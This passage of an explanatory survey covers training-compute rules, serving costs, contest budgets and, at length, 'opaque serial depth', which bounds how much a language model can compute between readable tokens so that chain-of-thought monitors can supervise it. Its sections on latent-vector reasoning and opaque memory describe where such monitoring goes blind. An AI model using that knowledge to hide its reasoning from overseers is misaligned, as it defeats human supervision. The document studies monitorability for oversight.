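where p_i is the prediction of copy i, and Mandal and colleagues fit the weights w_i on text that no copy trained on. The loss was 3.003, compared with 3.048 for eight separately trained networks with the same total number of passes. With 960 passes it fell to 2.987, a loss for which Q Labs' reference method would need about 12.9 times as much data.

Each copy has 1.8 billion parameters and needs its own forward pass, so running all 128 takes about as much arithmetic per token as running a single network with 230 billion parameters. The Slowrun does not limit this arithmetic, but Mandal and colleagues offer a way to reduce it by keeping only the copies with the largest weights w_i. With eight copies, their method needed about 67 passes to match the eight separate networks, compared with 56 with the best number of copies.

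| Technique | Parameter Golf: fixed bytes | Speedrun: fixed loss, least training time | Slowrun: fixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse number formats | 6-bit weights, to save space | 8-bit numbers in the output layer, to save time | not among the listed improvements |
| Repeated layers | three layers, run three times | would make every step slower | six layers, repeated late in training |
| Combining several networks | they would have to share 16 MB | they would have to share the training time | every unlimited record after the first |
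| Averaging weights over training | more than half of the strong submissions | tried without success | part of several records |
| Exclusive self-attention | 571 submissions | saved about 0.6 seconds | small gain, from 3.278 to 3.276 |

Exclusive self-attention appears in all three contests, probably because it adds almost no bytes or time and needs no extra data. Repeated layers and combined networks use more computation to save something else, so they do best where computation is plentiful.

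### Dividing training compute between parameters and data

Companies that train large models face a similar choice, because with a fixed amount of computation they can train a large network on little text or a smaller one on more. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) describes training more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and concludes that the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D should grow at the same rate. Later studies start from this rule.

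Training takes roughly 6 arithmetic operations per parameter and token, so the total is C ≈ 6ND. If the best ratio of tokens to parameters is r, then

N = √(C / 6r) and D = rN

The 2022 study put r, the ratio of training tokens to parameters, at about 20. For a network with 10 billion parameters, *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024) gives the rule's token count as 205.1 billion, and training on that many tokens takes about 1.23 × 10^22 operations. With four times as much computation, the rule gives 20 billion parameters and about 410 billion tokens.

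To test the rule, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation as an earlier model, Gopher, which has 280 billion. Chinchilla trained on four times as much text and did better on a wide range of tasks. It also needs about a quarter as much arithmetic to produce each token.

The best ratio of training tokens to parameters varies. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter. At a ratio of 11, the budget of 1.23 × 10^22 operations is enough to train a model with about 13.7 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens. A replication study, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), cites evidence that the best ratio is lower for better data. *More Compute Is What You Need* suggests, on preliminary evidence, that performance depends mostly on total computation, however it is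 divided between parameters and tokens.

The rule is a poor guide when text is scarce. For the Slowrun's 100 million tokens, it gives a network with only 5 million parameters, but the contest's first network was more than 500 times that size. Slowrun entrants can train such large networks because they have plenty of computation and pass over the same text many times.

### Adding the cost of serving

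The 2022 rule finds the best network for a given amount of training, without counting what it costs to run afterwards. A forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token. If users process S tokens over the network's lifetime, the total is

6ND + 2NS

As S grows, it becomes worthwhile to train a smaller network for longer. The following example uses a simplified formula, in which the part of the loss that more parameters or data can remove is proportional to

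N^(−1/3) + (D/20)^(−1/3)

The exponent is an invented round number, but the formula agrees with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The three networks in the table have the same loss. The last four columns give computation in units of 10^22 operations.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training only | With 100 billion tokens served | With 1 trillion served | With 10 trillion served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
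| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.20 | 1.40 | 3.20 | 21.20 |
| 5 billion | 493 billion | 1.48 | 1.58 | 2.48 | 11.48 |
| 2.5 billion | 2,850 billion | 4.27 | 4.32 | 4.77 | 9.27 |

Of the three networks, the largest requires the fewest total operations until users have processed about 280 billion tokens. The middle one requires the fewest at 1 trillion tokens, and the smallest at 10 trillion. Operations are only a rough guide to cost, because chips also use energy to move data. The example also assumes that there is enough text to train the smallest network.

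*More Compute Is What You Need* describes a trend among developers towards training on ten times as many tokens as the 2022 rule recommends, with Meta's Llama 3 models as the main example. It advises smaller networks and more data for anyone who wants models that are cheap to run.

### Many tokens or samples per question

The number of tokens served depends on the length of the answers as well as the number of questions. A trillion tokens could be a trillion one-token answers or a billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. For the same number of questions, a long chain of thought therefore favours a smaller network, if the smaller network can solve the problems with a chain of similar length.

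A model may also draw several answers to one question. If each answer is correct with probability p, the draws are independent, and a checker can recognise a correct answer, the chance of finding one in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network of 10 billion parameters is right 40 per cent of the time and one of 5 billion is right 30 per cent of the time. The larger network is better if each answers only once. But two answers from the larger network take as much computation as four of the same length from the smaller one, and the chance that at least one is right is then 64 per cent for the larger network and 76 per cent for the smaller. In the serving example, the smaller networks were preferable because they were equally good and took less computation to run, but here the smaller network is better even though each of its answers is less reliable.

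This advantage depends on the checker. Without one, the user may not know which of the several answers to believe. The draws also may not be independent, since an error in how the network processes a question is likely to recur in every draw.

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that training decisions should account for both the computation that repeated samples require and the improvement they bring. Work from 2023 had added the computation used in serving to the 2022 rule, but assumed a single pass for each query. With repeated samples included, the best use of computation is to train on more tokens than the 2022 rule recommends, which is what "overtraining" means in the title.

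### Training budgets and running budgets

A limit on training computation or data restricts the search for a program, so it affects only T(M), the weights that the training method T finds. The definition of l_opt should include only limits on the program itself when it runs, such as limits on memory, evaluation time or tokens per answer.

Of the three contests, only Parameter Golf sets explicit limits on both the size of the finished file and its running time. The speedrun's winner is the network that reaches a certain loss soonest, and the Slowrun's winner is the one that learns most from a fixed amount of text. Neither contest tests which network would be best on a given machine. A limit on training still has some indirect effect on running time. Each training step includes a forward pass, so a network that is slow to run is usually slow to train.

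Training budgets also rarely cover the whole search. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how coding agents spent two weeks looking for a better optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. In this version of the speedrun, the score is the number of training steps. The agents reduced it from 2,990, the best human result, to 2,930, using about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours that did not count towards the score. Parameter Golf likewise allowed entrants to tune their settings beforehand, but not to try thousands of random seeds and submit the luckiest result without saying so. The organisers conceded that there was no perfectly clear line between the two.

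The case for counting both budgets is that someone has to pay for both. A developer could choose the machine and the training method together so as to maximise

average of V(T(M), M, E) − c × (computation used by T)

where c is the price of training computation in units of utility. The best possible program may cost more to find than its advantage is worth, and the 1995 definition does not take this into account. For the network with 5 billion parameters in the serving example, training is 60 per cent of the total computation if users process 1 trillion tokens, but only 13 per cent if they process 10 trillion.

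It makes less sense to count training when judging the finished program. Suppose one company trains a network at great expense and another downloads a free copy of the weights. The two networks behave identically on identical chips, so it would be odd to call one optimal and the other not. The total compute for training and running a network is the right quantity for deciding whether and how to train it, while the 1995 definition is better for judging the network that results. Test-time training counts under either standard, because it happens while the agent is running and uses time the agent could have spent on something else.

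## Measurements of serial depth and reasoning in released models

A released model's design limits how many steps it can do in sequence before each token, even without the rules that a contest can impose on a running network. Anyone who knows the design can calculate a bound. The theorems on transformers describe only how this limit grows with the length of the text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates numerical bounds for particular models.

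A person or another model can read a chain of thought and look for signs of misbehaviour, but cannot read what happens inside a forward pass. To help with this supervision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the steps a model can take between one readable point and the next, and call the result opaque serial depth.

### Counting the steps between tokens

They treat the network as a circuit whose gates handle rounded real numbers instead of single bits. A gate may combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a simple function such as ReLU to one number. The depth of a function f is

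Depth(f) = min, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, because otherwise a giant look-up table could replace any network. Someone then marks the readable points, which are usually the tokens. For each readable point u, let f_u be the function that computes u from the readable points before it. Then

opaque serial depth = max of Depth(f_u) over all readable points u

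Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, but the depth of any circuit that computes the function is an upper bound on the minimum, and the network is almost such a circuit already. The main correction is to split up operations with many inputs, since a gate takes at most two. A sum of n terms becomes a tree of additions with log₂ n steps, rounded up.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the serial depth of a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps, one to multiply the input by its weights and one to apply ReLU. Each unit in the second hidden layer takes four steps, one to multiply its four inputs by weights, two to add the products and one to apply ReLU. The output unit takes three steps because it multiplies and adds in the same way but has no ReLU. The depth is therefore at most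 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

They then did the same by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens in the text:

| Model | Upper bound | At the maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the largest model's serial depth. Model size has a larger effect, but the largest model is only 2.6 times as deep as the smallest, with about 27 times as many parameters.

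A program that automates the calculation gives bounds about 28 per cent higher than these. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used it on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The model has 91 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active for any one token. The program's bound on its depth is 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and they conclude that such models probably have less depth than ordinary ones. This makes sense in principle, because experts run in parallel, so adding more of them adds parameters but few steps.

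Later figures for Gemma 4 show the opposite pattern. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports an upper bound on serial depth of 21,235 for the 26B model, which uses experts, and 13,750 for the 31B model, which does not. Using experts therefore does not guarantee a lower bound. Both figures come from the same program, but because they are only upper bounds, the true depths could be in either order.

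### Designs that carry unreadable state forward

An ordinary transformer's computation has to pass through a readable token after every forward pass, but other designs can avoid this. The table gives the growth rates that Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive for L layers, width D, a text of T tokens and R steps of reasoning. The last column applies the formulas, without their constant factors, to a hypothetical network with 30 layers, a width of 1,024, a text of 32,768 tokens and 1,000 steps of reasoning.

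| Design | Opaque serial depth grows like | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L (log T + log D) | 750 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | 327,980 |
| Transformer that reasons in vectors | L R (log T + log D) | 750,000 |
| Model with unreadable lasting memory | no limit in terms of L, T and D | grows with use |

In a recurrent network, each token's state feeds into the next token's state, so an unreadable chain of computation can run the whole length of the text. A transformer that reasons in vectors feeds its last layer's output back into its first layer instead of choosing a token. A model with lasting memory can load a vector it stored a week earlier, work on it and store the result, and the network's design doesn't limit how often it repeats this.

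Some recurrent networks are much shallower than the formula suggests. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that Mamba, a recurrent network, usually runs one token at a time but has a mathematically equivalent parallel form. This form adds only a logarithmic factor to the depth, much as a long list of permutations can be combined in fewer rounds by working in pairs. Depth is defined by the shallowest circuit that computes a function, so running the network in sequence on a chip does not increase it.

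### One network, two depths

The figures depend heavily on which points someone marks as readable. One example is DiffusionGemma, a Google model based on the 26B Gemma 4. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps, rather than writing from left to right. Each step passes to the next the current tokens and, for every position, a vector that blends the possible tokens according to their probabilities.

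If these vectors count as unreadable, all 48 steps form one long opaque computation, and Engels and colleagues get an upper bound on serial depth of 608,016. This is 28.6 times the figure for the ordinary Gemma 4 model. If the vectors count as readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the ordinary model's figure. The larger bound is a worst case, since the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps.

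To test whether the vectors are readable, Engels and colleagues restricted each one to the eight most probable tokens or, in another version, to tokens with a probability above 3 per cent. Neither limit lowered the model's scores on tests of coding, mathematics and science. They then looked at which tokens remained on 800 prompts from real users. With the probability limit, most were predictions of the final token in that position or a nearby one. The limit of eight also left many arbitrary tokens, because the top token often had a very high probability and the other seven meant little.

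Engels and colleagues take this as evidence that the vectors are largely readable. Sheffield and colleagues nevertheless classify DiffusionGemma as a model with high opaque depth, because they do not accept readability that someone has to establish by examining a trained network. In their proposal, published as a paper in November 2026, a point counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model started out, before any later training, with outputs at that point that imitate material people can understand, such as text, code or images.
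- Later changes have not expanded the range of possible outputs. This excludes vectors, blends of tokens and invented tokens with no human meaning.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat those outputs as another kind of data, for example as a code for its internal numbers.

The conditions also rule out training that sends gradients back through these points as if they were continuous numbers. A developer can check all of this before training begins, using only the design and the training plan. The drawback is that a chain of thought still counts as readable even if ordinary training later turns it into gibberish.

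Sheffield and colleagues also count steps differently. They let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and they fold several simple operations into one gate. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and text length S, the depth is then roughly

L (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with the logarithms rounded up. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a maximum length of 32,768, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. Their detailed calculation gives 1,954, less than half the earlier bound of 4,490 for the same network. Depths are therefore comparable only if whoever calculated them used the same rules.

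DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high serial depth because each of its 61 layers twice runs a normalising procedure of about 100 steps, which adds 12,200 to the total. The procedure handles only 16 numbers at a time and contains no learned weights, so hardly any reasoning could be hidden in it. Sheffield and colleagues call this inflated depth a flaw in their definition.

### Depth before a token and depth before an action

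Suppose Gemma 3 1B writes 1,000 tokens and then answers. It can take at most 4,490 sequential steps between one token and the next, but up to about 4.5 million before the answer. A similar network that reasons in 1,000 vectors instead of tokens has about the same depth before its answer, but all of it is opaque.

The two networks may be almost the same machine to a user who wants to know how well they can act, because the value V does not depend on whether anyone could have read the intermediate steps. They are very different to a supervisor who relies on reading those steps. The supervisor's bound concerns a single forward pass, while the user's concerns the whole chain. The boundary of the machine therefore depends partly on what one wants to know, as well as on how engineers built the system.

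Both numbers are upper bounds on capacity. A network with room for 4,490 steps may use very few of them on a given question. Finding out how many it uses requires testing the trained weights, because the number can't be calculated from the design alone.

### More and fewer reasoning tokens

Many developers now let customers choose how much a model reasons before it answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, gives scores for one OpenAI model at five effort settings on its results page *GPT-6 Astra*. Each score combines tests of knowledge, science, coding and office work.

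| Effort | Score | Output tokens for the whole test | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| Maximum | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

Raising the effort setting from low to medium adds nine points and uses about 8 million more tokens, while raising it from extra high to maximum adds two points and uses 22 million more. If we subtract points for each minute of waiting, maximum effort is best when the penalty is less than about 0.18 points per minute, high effort from there to 2.14, medium up to 2.57, and low above that. Extra high is never best on these figures, because it takes longer than high for the same rounded score. The weights may well be the same at every setting. If so, the effort setting is program text, like a prompt.

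Artificial Analysis also tested Astra with reasoning switched off, on an earlier version of the index. It scored 45 and produced 12 million tokens, while at maximum effort it scored 53 and produced 60 million. The comparison doesn't cleanly separate a forward pass from a chain of thought, because a model without reasoning tokens still writes its answers one token at a time and can work things out in them, and because many of the tasks take several turns.

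The gain from reasoning depends heavily on the model and the task. Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter model scores 55.9 on graduate-level science with reasoning and 41.7 without, according to figures cited by Manohararajah and Thangarasa. *ActuBench* (2026) compares six pairs of models on difficult actuarial questions. On average, reasoning added about 3.5 percentage points and multiplied the cost by about 2.5. Claude Opus 4.6 gained by far the most, rising from 85 to 98 per cent at 4.7 times the cost, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost two points.

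Released open models show a similar spread. In *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a set of conversation tests, Gemma-4-31B wrote 344 tokens per reply without reasoning and Qwen-3.6-27B wrote 372. With reasoning, Gemma wrote 3.7 times as many and Qwen 5.5 times as many, and both did better on most of the tests. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports that, on problems about mechanical systems, reasoning produced gains of 5 to 9 per cent for three models but losses for some Qwen models, although it raised the token count from dozens to thousands.

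*SyntaxBench* (2026) found that reasoning also made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes, a task it could already do well. A machine that allows a chain of thought can still run a program that answers at once, so its best program is at least as accurate as the best one without a chain of thought, as long as extra tokens are not penalised. When accuracy falls with reasoning switched on, the model is therefore making poor use of the machine that allows a chain of thought.

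### What the settings leave uncertain

The names of the settings are a poor guide to what the model does. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five leading models but warns that it could not match the amount of computation across companies. For one Gemini model, the lowest setting reduced reasoning without turning it off. Some models have no setting that turns reasoning off. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, found that Claude Fable 5 returns an error if a customer asks it not to reason.

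Moon also gave Claude Sonnet 5 the 30 problems of AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, five times with high effort requested and five times with no effort specified. High effort is the documented default, so the two requests should have had the same effect. Accuracy was 92.7 per cent with high effort requested and 91.3 per cent with none specified, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but the average cost per call was 8.0 cents and 7.0 cents respectively. Among the calls that requested high effort, half cost about 4 cents or less, and the most expensive cost 59 cents. Under a given effort setting, the model determines the length of its chain of thought, so the running time depends largely on the program.

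A model may also answer correctly without reasoning tokens because it remembers the answer. In preliminary tests, Sonnet at low effort solved two problems from the 2025 competition with about ten output tokens each. On the same-numbered problems from the 2026 competition, which took place after its training data ended, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens. Moon treats the short answers as a sign that the model had retrieved them. A researcher who tested only the 2025 problems could have mistaken this retrieval for mathematics done in the forward pass.

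### What the model has computed before it writes

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained small networks to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations at each point in the chain of thought. If the model had worked out the answer in advance, these networks should have been able to predict it early.

On tasks with many explicit steps, the add-on could not predict the answer before the model had worked through the steps. When asked whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times, the models did little better than guessing without a chain of thought. With one, the add-on's accuracy stayed near 50 per cent while the model counted, and passed 90 per cent only when the model had counted the last digit. In a task about paths in a graph, the add-on could likewise predict the answer only once the model had written out a complete path or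 cycle.

The model probably fails to count in one pass because its weights do not use the available depth for counting, rather than because it lacks depth. A tree of two-input gates can compute in seven steps whether 100 bits contain an odd number of 1s, and a model with dozens of layers has room for far more steps than that.

On easier tasks, such as questions of general knowledge, Xu and colleagues found early signs of the answer, which they describe as a rough impression because the prediction became stable only near the end. They used such signals to decide when to skip the chain of thought, which let Qwen3-32B answer up to 16.2 per cent of questions directly with almost no loss of accuracy. The add-ons that make these predictions can miss information stored in a form they did not learn to read, so a failed prediction is weaker evidence than a successful one.

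How much a model can do in one pass also changes from one generation to the next. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes also help. Better weights alone can improve prediction, so a model may come to need fewer written steps even if its depth stays the same.

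### Tools and memory outside the model

In one of the two replies to 378 × 64, the model gave a calculator's result without having a calculator. If it had one, the same model with the same weights would only have to copy the two numbers into a request and copy the result back. The calculator would then be part of the machine by the same tests that include the chip. If the model writes a Python program and runs it, the Python interpreter is part of the machine, and the code is part of the internal state because it is generated text.

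Sheffield and colleagues, by contrast, exclude any computer that a model uses through tool calls. This suits their question of how much a model can work out unobserved, because the requests and results pass through readable text. Someone who wants to know what the system can achieve would need to include the computer, because a short program can run for billions of sequential steps, far more than the model could take by writing tokens.

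Memory can extend the machine beyond a single conversation. In a test with a simulated humanoid robot, Artificial Analysis (2026) lets a model practise each task five times, keeping only the notes and code it wrote, and then tests it on ten new scenes. The model's weights do not change, so anything it learned from practice must be in those files. Testing it on one scene without them would therefore measure a smaller machine.

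Notes in ordinary language add nothing to opaque serial depth, however long the model keeps them, but stored vectors can add to it every time the model reads and rewrites them. Customers cannot always find out which of the two a product uses. Simon Willison, a programmer, describes on his blog a test set-up for GPT-6 Astra in which the software keeps "opaque reasoning state" from one request to the next. If this state is ordinary text that OpenAI hides from customers, it adds no depth under Sheffield and colleagues' criteria. If it consists of vectors, a long series of requests could count as a single opaque computation.
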